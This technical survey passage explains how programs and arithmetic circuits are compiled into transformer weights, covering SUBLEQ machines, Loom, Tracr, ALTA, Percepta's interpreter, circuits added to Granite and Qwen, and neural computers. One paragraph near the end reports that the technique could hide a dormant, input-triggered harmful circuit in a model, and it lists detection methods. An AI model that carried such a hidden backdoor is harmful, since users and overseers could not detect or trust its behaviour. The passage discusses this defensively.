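| 3: SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 4) | −3 − (−3) = 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4, by the branch |

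The third instruction only resets Z for later use. Every branch here leads to the next instruction, but a branch to an earlier one would create a loop. To stop, a program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and branches to itself, so further passes leave the table unchanged.

### How the layers carry out an instruction

Each column of the table is one location. The first columns form a scratchpad, which works like a processor's registers, followed by the data memory and then the program. Numbers are in binary, with +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. Negative numbers use two's complement, the standard binary format for them. Each column also contains its own address in the same +1/−1 notation. In a table of eight columns, the address 5 (binary 101) is written (+1, −1, +1).

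These position codes let attention find a column. The inner product of two codes is the number of bits minus 2 for each bit that differs. The code for 5 (101) has an inner product of 3 with itself, 1 with the code for 4 (100) and −3 with the code for 2 (010). The scratchpad holds the program counter, which is the position code of the column with the current instruction. With the program counter as the scratchpad's query and the other columns' position codes as keys, that column gets the highest score. A factor λ multiplies the scores before the softmax, like the key strength β in the Neural Turing Machine. At λ = 10, a column whose address differs in one bit gets e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of the correct column's weight.

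Queries and keys use the same matrix, so the scratchpad column matches itself as well as the instruction's column. Attention therefore returns the average of the scratchpad's old contents and the instruction. The ReLU network in the same layer doubles this average and subtracts the old contents, which leaves the instruction. For example, if the old bit is −1 and the new one is +1, the average is 0, and 2 × 0 − (−1) = +1. An extra row marks the scratchpad columns so that the network changes only those. Writing to memory works the same way, except that the network changes the memory column.

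Of the ten layers, one fetches the instruction and one reads cells a and b with two attention heads. Three layers subtract by flipping the bits of the first number, adding one, and adding the result to the second number. One layer writes the difference to memory, three handle the branch, and the last removes small errors.

For the branch, the network computes a flag, which is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. It then computes each bit of the new program counter from the corresponding bit p of the next instruction's address and bit q of address c:

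new bit = 2·ReLU(p − flag) + 2·ReLU(q − (1 − flag)) − 1

If the flag is 1, the first term is zero and the formula returns q. If the flag is 0, the second term is zero and the formula returns p.

Giannou and colleagues also designed a more flexible instruction, FLEQ, which replaces the subtraction with any function from a fixed set, such as matrix multiplication. With FLEQ, transformers of 12 or 13 layers can work as a calculator, invert a matrix or train a small neural network. *Looped Transformers*, a 2026 survey, lists several looped transformers that other researchers have since built for particular procedures. One is a one-layer design that combines a sequence of elements from any finite group, which amounts to computing parity when the group has two elements.

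### Loom: 22 operations in eight layers

Turkcan published Loom in April 2026. It keeps the table of +1 and −1 values and still executes one instruction per pass, but it offers 22 operations and needs only eight layers.

| Layer | Task | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction at the program counter | 1 |
| 2 | Read the operands, identify the operation, prepare two numbers | 3 |
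| 3 | Follow pointers or search memory, then snap the two numbers to ±1 | 2 |
| 4 | Subtract one number from the other | 0 |
| 5 | Write the result to memory | 2 |
| 6 | Compute the branch flag and the next address | 0 |
| 7 | Choose between the next address and the branch target | 0 |
| 8 | Snap memory and program counter to ±1 | 0 |

The design stays small because every operation ends in the same subtraction, performed by layer 4. Layer 2 only has to prepare the two numbers: b and −c to add c to b, b and −1 to increase b by one, or c and 0 to copy c. For a logical operation such as AND, layer 2 computes the result bit by bit, and layer 4 subtracts 0 from it. An instruction has three address fields, and the first 32 addresses belong to the scratchpad, so a value below 32 in the first field can serve as an operation number. A value of 32 or more means an ordinary SUBLEQ.

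Layer 4 does the subtraction that took Giannou and colleagues three layers. For each bit of the answer, let P be its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), and let D be the difference between the two numbers, counting only this bit and the lower ones. The answer bit is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or between P and 2P − 1, and 0 otherwise. ReLU units can test this because, for any whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Three such pairs are enough for each bit.

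The second step of the earlier addition, 5 − (−3), shows the method. In eight bits, 5 is 00000101 and −3 is 11111101. The lowest three bits of the two numbers agree, so D is 0 at each of those positions and the answer bits are 0. For the bit worth 8, the lowest four bits are 0101 and 1101, so D = 5 − 13 = −8, which lies between −8 and −1, and the answer bit is 1. For the bit worth 16, D = 5 − 29 = −24, which is outside both ranges, so the answer bit is 0. D is also outside both ranges for the remaining bits, so the answer is 00001000, or 8.

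A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions. It supports whole numbers, loops, conditions, arrays and simple functions. The choice of instructions strongly affects the length of the compiled program. Without STORE, which writes to a cell whose address is a variable, the compiler has to add a test for every possible position in an array. Adding STORE shortened a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

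### Table sizes, programs and cost

Turkcan built Loom in three sizes. All of them use eight-bit numbers, from −128 to 127.

| Table (rows × columns) | Parameters | Data cells | Instruction slots | File size | Example programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 × 512 | not reported | 160 | 320 | 7.4 MB | Sudoku solver (284 instructions) |
| 155 × 1,024 | 4.7 million | 64 | 928 | about 16 MB | Snake (210), shooting game (531) |
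| 164 × 2,048 | 9.0 million | 224 | 1,792 | about 29 MB | Game of Life (570) |

About 99.9% of the weights in the middle version are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values.

The shooting game, which uses graphics from the 1993 game Doom, runs all its game logic on the transformer. In a second demonstration, built on Doom's first level, the enemies' behaviour runs instead on an ordinary interpreter for Loom's instructions, according to Turkcan's project page.

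The amount of computation in a pass depends on the size of the table, not on the length of the program or how long it has been running. Percepta's interpreter, by contrast, records its run in a text that keeps growing. In Loom, a longer program requires a table with more columns. Doubling the number of columns adds only nine rows, but it quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 1 million per head at 1,024 columns to 4.2 million at 2,048, because standard attention compares every column with every other. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary. Giannou and colleagues point out that only the scratchpad has to be compared with the whole table, which would make the number of comparisons proportional to the number of columns.

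The machine is slow because each pass does millions of multiplications to execute one instruction. On a graphics card from 2022, the middle version takes about 10 milliseconds per pass. One update of Snake takes about 84 passes, or 0.8 seconds, and one update of the shooting game takes about 500 passes, or 5 seconds. Turkcan also ran the network on a reconfigurable chip, where a pass took about 0.3 seconds. The test reported for that chip ran a single instruction, which increased a 5 to a 6.

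### RASP, Tracr and ALTA

Choosing weights by hand is laborious, and several groups have written compilers that set them automatically. Most build on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tracr* how RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies a function at every position of a sequence, as a feed-forward layer does. A selector specifies which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values there, as attention does. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and the third position selects the first two, it receives 15.

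A RASP program can sort numbers in two steps. First, it counts how many other numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. Then it moves every number to its place. For 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, and the result is 1, 2, 3. This simple version fails if a number occurs twice, because both copies get the same place.

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each can produce. It then turns each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers and writes out the weight matrices. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the activation vectors, so a reader can look up its value at any layer. Lindner and colleagues wanted models with a known mechanism so that researchers could test interpretability methods on them.

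*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) criticises RASP for assuming a form of attention that softmax is not known to reproduce exactly. It proposes a narrower language, C-RASP, that compiles exactly into softmax transformers. Tracr also needs the maximum input length in advance, and its models have no loop, so a program with more steps needs more layers.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) added loops in *ALTA*. An ALTA program lists its variables, the attention heads that copy values between positions, and the rules for changing the variables. The compiler turns these into one block of layers, which runs repeatedly until a chosen variable signals the end. One of their programs computes parity by passing a running result along the sequence. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first pass combines the first two digits, and the second pass combines their result with the third digit. This leaves 1, 1, 0,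 where the last digit is the parity of the whole input. The version that refers to neighbours by relative position has seven rules and works for inputs of any length.

Shaw and colleagues also wrote a SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA. It needs three layers per instruction and lets programs change their own instructions, but its number of rules grows with the cube of the number of values a cell can hold. An eight-bit cell can hold 256 values, and 256 cubed is about 16.8 million. Giannou and colleagues' design avoids this growth because it works on individual bits.

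### What the designers proved and what they tested

These machines suit the simulation relation well because the decoder only has to read the signs in the memory and program counter rows. A proof for one step, covering every valid table, would then be enough. Loom's middle version has 512 bits of data and a ten-bit program counter, so a single program has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible states. That is too many to test, but each instruction uses only a few cells.

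Giannou and colleagues give a written proof that follows the table through all the steps of an instruction. They acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse the effects of finite precision. The printed proof also contains at least two sign errors. For instance, the flag formula includes the term ReLU(1 + N − S), where N is the number of bits in the result and S is their sum. Because S is never larger than N, this term is always positive, and a machine built to this formula could never continue to the next instruction in the list. Changing +N to −N corrects it. Such errors are easy to fix, but they show why a proof checked by software would be better.

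Turkcan proved only that the subtraction layer is correct, and confirmed this by running the layer on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Another 111 tests cover the rest of the machine: 42 of single operations, 19 of instructions with several writes, and 50 of compiled C programs with up to 1,000 steps. All passed, and an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions gave identical results.

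A proof for the whole machine looks feasible. Apart from LOAD, STORE and FIND, each of Loom's operations depends on at most two eight-bit values, so these 19 operations have about 1.2 million cases in total. LOAD and STORE, which read and write through pointers, involve a third value and have about 16.8 million cases each. A computer could run all of these cases. The prover would still have to show that attention selects the right columns for every address, including when two addresses coincide, and that the other columns add too little to matter.

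FIND, which searches memory for a value, is harder to verify because its result depends on every cell. The result is also undefined if the value is missing or occurs twice. If cells 2 and 3 both match, the network returns the average of their addresses, in which the last bit is 0 instead of +1 or −1. LOAD and STORE go wrong if a pointer lies outside the memory. The compiler does not check that FIND has a unique match. A proof would therefore cover only programs that never reach these cases, and someone would have to show that each program avoids them. Users who write in C also depend on the compiler, which Turkcan tested but did not prove correct.

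The clamping layers are essential to any such proof, because every soft read adds a small error. Layer 8 removes errors of up to 0.1 after each pass, as in the parity example. Layer 3 snaps the two numbers to exact values before the subtraction, whose proof assumes exact inputs. Without layer 3, even a tiny error could matter, because the calculation multiplies errors in the higher bits by up to 64. If the two numbers are equal and the top bit of the first is too low by 0.01, D is −0.64 instead of 0, and the top bit of the answer is +0.28 instead of −1. Turkcan does not prove that errors stay below 0.1 in every possible pass.

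FLEQ's cells can hold arbitrary real numbers, so they can't be clamped to fixed values, and errors accumulate. Giannou and colleagues handle this by allowing each of T steps only 1/T of the total error. The designer therefore has to fix the number of steps in advance and choose λ to match. A run ten times longer requires adding only about 2.3 to λ, but no single λ works for runs of every length.

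Another solution is to rule out intermediate values. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network that runs SUBLEQ with only three weight values and a state of exact zeros and ones, so there is no drift to correct.

### Whether training would find such weights

A common objection to these constructions, and to proofs of Turing completeness, is that training might never find such weights. Shaw and colleagues tested this with parity, for which they had programs that a transformer can provably represent. They trained networks on sequences of up to 20 digits and tested them on up to 40. Some networks learned only from final answers. In others, the feed-forward layers learned from the execution traces of an ALTA program, and the compiler set the remaining weights. One of these programs processed the sequence step by step, and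 another counted all the ones in a single pass and looked up whether the total was odd.

| Training data | Accuracy, up to 20 digits | Accuracy, more than 20 digits | Accuracy, more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, step by step, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces, step by step, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces, counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only (eight networks) | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

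Guessing would give 50%. The networks trained on final answers behaved like the counting program, which has no entry for totals missing from the training set. The step-by-step program needs only seven rules for this training set, compared with 31 for the counting program, but Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favours methods that need few layers.

The same pattern held on SCAN, a set of tasks in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled program solved every example. Trained transformers with up to 512 layers scored at most 13% on the hardest test sets.

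Shaw and colleagues also explain part of the failure mathematically. If the training examples never use some rule of a program, or some condition within a rule, some of the compiled network's weights can change without affecting any prediction on those examples. With absolute positions, for instance, sequences of 20 digits contain no information about position 30. If the examples do use every rule and condition, the compiled weights are a local optimum of the training objective, meaning that changing any single weight slightly makes the result worse, but training may still end up at a different optimum.

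In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that a large enough ensemble of two-layer networks can learn to execute a close variant of SUBLEQ exactly, with high probability, and that the number of training examples needed grows only logarithmically. The proof applies in the limit of infinitely wide networks and relies on training data that isolate the rule for each bit, so whoever prepares the data must already know the procedure. The result answers the objection for single instructions taught this way, but not for networks that have to discover a procedure from final answers.

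Even a little training can change a compiled network's encoding. Lindner and colleagues compressed the activations of their sorting network by training one additional matrix and keeping all other weights fixed. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original had a separate dimension for every possible position. A decoder written for the original would therefore give wrong results on the compressed network. Similarly, *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to reproduce the activations of a compiled program, and a proof about that program does not carry over to the language model.

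A loop also doesn't guarantee that a trained network repeats one step. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), transformers learned to follow eight links through a graph, using a block of two layers that ran either six or eight times. They were trained only on the final answer. The researchers read out a prediction after every pass and found that networks could reach the same node by different routes, and that a single network could use different methods in different passes. Each pass in Loom corresponds to one step of a program by design, but a checker cannot assume this about a trained loop.

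## Interpreters and arithmetic circuits compiled into language models

Loom and its predecessors overwrite part of a table at every step. An ordinary language model cannot do this because it only appends tokens to a text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a transformer that runs programs under this restriction, which Tzamos and others built at the AI company Percepta. Its weights contain an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs' instructions one at a time, and the text it writes is the execution trace.

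### Percepta's interpreter

The network has 7 layers with 18 attention heads each. It represents each token by 36 numbers, and each head works with only two numbers per token. The interpreter runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers for C and C++ can produce. The network writes the trace after the compiled program in the text.

WebAssembly keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list in which instructions add and remove values at one end. The trace for 3 + 5 begins as follows, leaving out two further flags in each commit token:

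| Instruction | Tokens the network writes | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | 03 00 00 00, commit(+1) | 3 |
| Put 5 on the stack | 05 00 00 00, commit(+1) | 3, 5 |
| Add the top two values | 08 00 00 00, commit(−1) | 8 |

The network then outputs the 8 and halts. The four bytes are a 32-bit number with the lowest byte first, and the commit token records the change in the stack's depth. No instruction takes more than about five tokens. The theoretical construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) writes every address and value bit by bit, so a single memory write with 32-bit addresses and values takes 67 tokens.

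Percepta's trace is shorter partly because it records changes, from which the network computes the totals. An attention head that gives every earlier token the same weight returns the average of their values, and multiplying this by the number of tokens gives the sum. In the example, the average of +1, +1 and −1 is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a stack depth of 1. The network tracks its position in the program in the same way.

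### Looking up an address with two numbers

To read memory, the network has to find the token that wrote to a given address. A token that writes to address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a token that reads address q has the query (q, 1). Their inner product is

2qj − j² = q² − (q − j)²

The term q² is the same for every key. The term (q − j)² is 0 if j equals q and at least 1 for any other whole number, so the right address always gets the highest score. For q = 3, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. One number per key would not be enough, because the score would rise or fall steadily with j and the largest or smallest address would score highest. The heads use hard-max attention, which takes only the value with the highest score, so a read adds none of the blending error that Loom has to remove.

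The formula alone does not handle overwriting. A read should return the latest value written to an address, but two writes to one address have the same key, and hard-max attention as Tzamos defines it averages the values in a tie. A related project, *llm provable computer*, keeps a separate history for each address and uses the step number as the first coordinate, so the query (1, 0) selects the latest write. Another solution would be to add a small bonus to −j² that grows with each step but always stays below 1.

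Precision also limits the range of addresses, because the correct address outscores the next best by only 1, while the numbers grow with the square of the address. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the scores are exact for addresses up to 4,096. Above that, rounding can make them wrong. For q = 5,000, the key of address 5,001 should contain −25,010,001, but this rounds to −25,010,000, so addresses 5,000 and 5,001 both score 25,000,000. With 64-bit numbers, the scores are exact up to about address 95 million.

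### How a convex hull speeds up the search

For a trace of a million tokens, standard attention makes about 500 billion query-key comparisons per head, while Percepta's method needs about 20 million.

A key made of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a query is a direction. The key with the highest score is the point farthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points, so the search can ignore the points inside it.

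The address keys all lie on a parabola, so they are all on the hull and none can be ignored. The search is still fast because the scores, taken in order along the hull, rise to a maximum and then fall, as in 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. It can compare two neighbouring points in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the maximum, and repeat. It finds the best of a million points in about 20 comparisons, and doubling the number of points adds one more. The system updates the hull as the network writes new tokens.

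The method depends on very small heads. Tzamos notes that it extends to three numbers per head but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that. Tzamos proposes approximating softmax attention by retrieving only the k highest-scoring keys. It is an open question how capable a large language model with two-number heads would be.

### Speed, weights and reproductions

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or at least 6,000 instructions per second. Loom executes about 100 instructions per second on a graphics card, though its instructions are different. In one demonstration, Tzamos's network used a compiled Sudoku solver to solve a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, enough time for about 5 million tokens at the reported speed. It also solved every puzzle in the benchmarks that Tzamos used. In another demonstration, according to a summary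 on daily.dev, the network ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of items.

Tzamos writes that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. In effect, this claims a simulation relation between the network and a WebAssembly interpreter. The decoder would be very simple because the state is in the text. However, Tzamos explains the memory lookup in the post without proving that every instruction works.

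The post was also unclear about where the weights came from. Tzamos writes in one passage that the model "learns" an interpreter, and in the next he mentions the compilation machinery that generated the weights. Turkcan still listed them as "constructed or trained, unspecified" in April 2026, although Percepta had by then released code that compiles programs directly into transformer weights and includes the convex-hull search. A follow-up post, summarised in PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, also describes conversion from programs. A compiler therefore produced the interpreter, and the interpreter's accuracy is not evidence that training could produce one.

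Others have rebuilt the design. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes a version based only on the post, whose compiled weights produced the same tokens as a conventional interpreter. An attempt to train the same machine failed on addition. The code for this version, *llm as computer*, supports 55 instructions and runs at up to 126 million steps per second. At that speed, a processor core has only a few dozen clock cycles per step, too few for a full pass through a transformer, so the fastest version probably does the lookups directly and skips most of the network's arithmetic. In another build, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a compiler also sets all the weights, and the model finds its operands with quadratic keys. These projects show that the design works, but only on the programs they ran.

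### Adding a calculator to a trained model

Percepta's network can only run programs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) instead adds circuits for exact arithmetic to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a tighter limit on multiplication. When the text contains a suitable problem followed by an equals sign, the circuit writes the answer, and the language model then continues the text.

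Both models represent each token by 2,560 numbers. Sah added 1,140 more in Granite and 2,555 more in Qwen to give the circuits their own space. In Granite's 40 layers, the first 11 detect the problem and collect the digits, the next 19 calculate, and the last 10 write the answer. Only 1.33 million of the added weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen are nonzero, less than 0.06% of each model's size.

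The main obstacle is normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward step, these models divide the whole vector by its root mean square, a measure of the average size of its entries. If a circuit stores a 7 in the vector (7, 1, 0, 0), normalisation turns the 7 into 1.98. If the language model puts a 20 in the third place, the same 7 becomes 0.66. The circuit's designer cannot know the divisor in advance, and it varies more than 250-fold. The feed-forward layers also have no added constants, so a circuit cannot directly compare its signal with a fixed number.

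Sah's remedy is to store a reference value of 1 next to each signal, as in the second position of the example. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so their ratio is still 7. To recover the signal, the circuit has to divide it by the reference, but its layers have no division operation.

Each neuron in these layers multiplies two inputs after passing one of them through a smooth function, SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Sah gives neuron number k a scale α, feeds it −α times the reference and −α times the signal, and gets

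SiLU(−αλ) · (−αλx) = x · t² / (1 + eᵗ), where t = αλ

The result is the true signal x multiplied by a number that depends only on t. This number is largest when t is about 2.2 and close to zero when t is very small or very large. A single neuron therefore works only for some values of λ. Sah uses a series of neurons, each with a scale 1.73 times the previous one, and adds their outputs. The table shows how much each neuron contributes to the answer for two values of λ.

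| Neuron's scale α | Contribution, λ = 1 | Contribution, λ = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33, all together | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.33 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.58 | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| 1.00 | 18.0% | 30.2% |
| 1.73 | 30.2% | 28.5% |
| 3.00 | 28.5% | 9.9% |
| 5.21 | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| 9.03 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

When λ grows by a factor of 1.73, each neuron contributes what the next one in the series contributed before, so the total stays the same. For values of λ in between, the total changes by less than one part in 100,000. Multiplying the total by a constant gives x. When Sah replaced the series with neurons of a single scale, accuracy fell to 8.3% in Granite and 20.0% in Qwen.

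Moving digits from one token to another raises the same problem, because every token has its own λ. The circuit sends the reference along with the digit, and the receiving token divides the digit by the reference. In Granite, the circuit's attention heads also have to stay inactive when there is nothing to fetch. Sah chose their weights so that, within a range of 1,024 tokens, every token other than the intended one gets a negative score. An idle head then attends mainly to tokens that carry a zero.

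Making the vector longer also changes its average, which would disturb the original model. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the original normalisation weights by √(d/(d + K)), where d is the original length and K the number of added entries. Without this correction, Qwen's score on a set of school science questions fell from about 93% to 38.5%.

### Accuracy and language ability

Sah tested the models on 1,200 problems with numbers of one to six digits.

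| Measure | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, first number in the output correct | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Fine-tuned model | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Digits written by the circuit correct, 16-bit arithmetic | 99.17% | 100% |
| Digits written by the circuit correct, 32-bit arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| First number in the output correct, 16-bit arithmetic | 97.08% | 99.50% |

The last row is lower because the language model sometimes adds digits after the circuit has finished. Given "5284 + -57=", Granite's circuit wrote the correct answer, 5227, and the language model then added 84, two digits from the original problem. This rarely happened when the problem was part of a sentence.

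Sah fine-tuned the comparison models by training about 6 million added weights on 12,800 examples for 400 steps. The fine-tuned models could not continue a sentence fluently after an answer, while the models with circuits did so in 98% and 100% of 50 cases. The fine-tuned models are a weak baseline because the training was short and, in the comparison that includes them, Sah lists the unmodified Qwen at 73.7%, above the fine-tuned version. Longer training might have produced much better results.

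The circuits had little effect on the models' other abilities. On 4,392 questions about mathematics, science, logic and medicine, Granite's average score rose from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen's from 66.14% to 66.37%. None of the 11,134 texts that Sah used to check for false activation triggered the circuits.

An earlier version of the circuit for Granite shows that a correct circuit can still make the whole model worse. Granite's vocabulary has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, but this version wrote every digit as a separate token. On 60 word problems, Granite's score fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. Sah found that in 18 of the 19 problems Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly but the language model had misread the answer. For instance, it turned 64 into 6.4 and rejected a correct 1250. After Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in Granite's usual groups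 of digits, the score rose to 70%.

### Why the proof holds in 32 bits but not in 16

Multiplying two digits gives at most 81, and the circuit has to split such values into a digit and a carry. A value of 39 carries 3 and a value of 40 carries 4, so the circuit tests whether the value is above 39.5. The correct value is always at least 0.5 from such a threshold, so an error smaller than 0.5 does not change the carry.

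Sah adds the largest possible errors from the limited series of neurons and from rounding the weights, sums and result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is below 0.15 for every value up to 81. This proves that every carry is correct if the circuit's inputs are correct.

Both models normally run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so rounding the result can add up to 0.25 to the other errors. For a value of 81, Sah's bound rises to 1.43. The bound stays below 0.5 only for values up to 28, so the proof does not rule out a wrong carry for values from 29 to 81. In Granite, Sah measured errors of 0.12 to 0.50 in this range and found wrong carries in about 1% of cases. Qwen's circuit writes single digits, which avoids the step where these errors arose, and it made no mistakes on the 1,200 test problems.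 If those problems are a random sample, its true error rate is likely below about 0.25%, but that could still mean many wrong answers, since there are about 4 trillion possible additions alone.

A practical solution is to run only the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic and leave the rest of the model in a smaller format. Precision matters even more for division, where an experimental circuit was correct on all 10,000 test problems in 32-bit arithmetic but on only 56.1% in bfloat16. Compressing the circuit's weights to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, produced errors of 37 or more.

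The proof covers the carries and some other parts of the circuit, but not the language model's behaviour before and after the calculation. Sah checked the constants with software but points out that this does not make it a machine-checked proof.

### Processors and a story generator inside Qwen

Sah's circuits pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so they cannot run a loop of unlimited length. Other developers have compiled entire processors into language models. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two projects by Divyansh Agrawal. Qwenputer adds a 32-bit RISC-V processor to Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU extends it with a unit that processes several numbers at once. QwenPU can run a small story-writing language model, stories260K, as an ordinary C program. Each character of the story takes about 25,000 tokens of the larger model.

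Chawla and Dhiman reduced this to one token per character by compiling a story generator directly into added layers, without a processor in between. They first trained a generator with small integer weights and neurons that output 0 or 1, because the larger model's bfloat16 numbers represent whole numbers exactly only up to 256. A neuron outputs 1 if its input sum reaches a threshold, which two ReLU units can test, as in Loom's subtraction layer. The possible sums span at most 511, so the compiler can keep the units' values within the exact range.

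The new generator, however, predicts text less well than stories260K, needing 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories compared with 0.894. Within a few sentences, its stories become inconsistent about their characters. The combined model also takes up 18.1 GB, although the Qwen model inside it has only 0.8 billion parameters.

The compiled generator produced the same characters as a separate integer version in runs of 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that such tests do not cover every sequence. Even a complete proof would show only that the compiled network matches the integer version, which is a trained network, and nobody knows what most of its 5.7 million weights do.

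### The case for an external tool

A language model can also write a short program or formula for ordinary software to run, which is simpler than compiling a processor into the weights. In Sah's comparison, a Python program that recognised the problems and calculated the answers scored 100% on the same arithmetic test, with no change to the model.

Tzamos replies that tool use is opaque because the model hands over control and gets back only an answer, whereas Percepta's network writes down every intermediate step. But an ordinary interpreter can also record each step, and programmers can inspect its execution with a debugger. A participant in a forum discussion of the post, *executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference*, objected that this ability is lost when execution moves into the model. The objection applies less to Percepta's network, which keeps a record,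 than to circuits such as Sah's. However, the speed of Percepta's network depends on convex-hull software outside the weights, which anyone checking the system would also have to check.

Sah replies that some organisations run models on isolated or regulated systems, where letting a model execute arbitrary code would give attackers another way in. This is a good reason to restrict what a tool can do, but a calculator that accepts only numbers and three operations does not execute arbitrary code either. The argument is stronger where the operator can load a model file but cannot install any other software.

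Chawla and Dhiman make a similar case for keeping everything in one file, but they concede that a separate story generator could also run locally, would be easier to update and might need fewer resources. They did not compare the two arrangements. Their system still uses an outside program to decide when to call the generator, based on the larger model's yes-or-no judgement. In a test with 60 messages, the system wrongly sent four to the generator, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

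On present evidence, an external tool is the better choice for most exact calculations. It is faster and easier to replace, and its developers can test it without the language model.

### Checking a trace and checking a circuit

A user who doubts an answer from Percepta's network can run the same WebAssembly program on an ordinary interpreter and compare the two traces. The first difference shows where the network went wrong. If the traces match, the answer is correct for that run, regardless of how the network produced it. But this check repeats the whole computation, and the user could have run the ordinary interpreter in the first place.

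Each step depends on the program and a few earlier entries in the trace, so a checker can verify steps in any order or on many machines at once. Checking only a random sample takes less work and would probably reveal frequent errors, but it could easily miss a single wrong step among millions.

Sah's circuits output only the final digits, so the carries and intermediate sums exist as activations but don't appear in the text. A calculator can confirm the answer, but finding the cause of a wrong one requires access to the model's internals and a list of what each added entry means. Sah has that list because the compiler assigned the meanings, and could therefore tell that Granite's circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 failed word problems.

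Someone who downloads a model may not know that it contains a circuit. Sah warns that an attacker could use the same technique to hide a harmful function that stays completely inactive until a particular input appears. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would be unlikely to find it. Sah recommends comparing the model file's cryptographic fingerprint and the sizes of its weight matrices with those of the developer's official version. Sah also recommends searching the weights for signs of an added circuit, such as blocks with no connection to the rest of the model.

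## Neural Computers: learning to imitate a whole computer from screen recordings

A compiler produces network weights whose meaning is known in advance. In April 2026, Zhuge and colleagues from Meta AI and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology instead trained video generators on recordings of computer screens, to find out how much of a computer's behaviour a network can learn from what a user sees and does. They call such a network a neural computer, and their long-term aim is for it to replace the computer it imitates.

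### One state for processor, memory and display

An ordinary computer has separate parts for processing, storage, and input and output. In a neural computer, a single latent state h does all of these jobs. Two equations define a step:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t)

x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x_t is the current screen image and u_t is the user's action, such as a click or a key press. F computes the new state. G turns that state into a probability distribution over screen images, and the system samples the next image from it.

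Suppose a user types "uname -s", which prints the name of the operating system's core, and presses Enter. F has to detect that a command is waiting and compute its effect, and G has to draw the word "Linux" on the next line. No other part of the system stores files, running processes or a list of commands.

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a predecessor, already had this structure. It used two LSTMs with 2.2 billion parameters as F and an image generator with 263 million parameters as G. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. The training data were about 122,000 half-minute recordings of a Linux desktop with four applications. Most recordings came from random mouse and keyboard input, and 2,000 came from an AI agent. Data processing and training took about 23,000 GPU-hours. The network generates 18 images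 per second, fast enough for a person to use it live.

People who compared the network's clips of up to 20 seconds with recordings of the real desktop did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. The cursor was off by about 1.5 pixels on average. The network was much less reliable when the screen changed substantially, for example when an application opened. Rivard and colleagues sorted such changes into 73 kinds, and the network produced the right kind in 37.7% of cases. Some mismatches were not errors, since a real application may also open a little earlier or later.

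They also tested the network's memory. A user created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it after a delay. The training examples of this task had a delay of 8 frames. With delays of 64, 128 and 256 frames, the folder reappeared in 52%, 60% and 62% of cases. When the user had not created a folder, the network drew one in at most 3% of cases. The latent state therefore kept the information for up to 17 seconds while it was off screen. But 38% to 48% of the folders disappeared, which is too many for a real file system.

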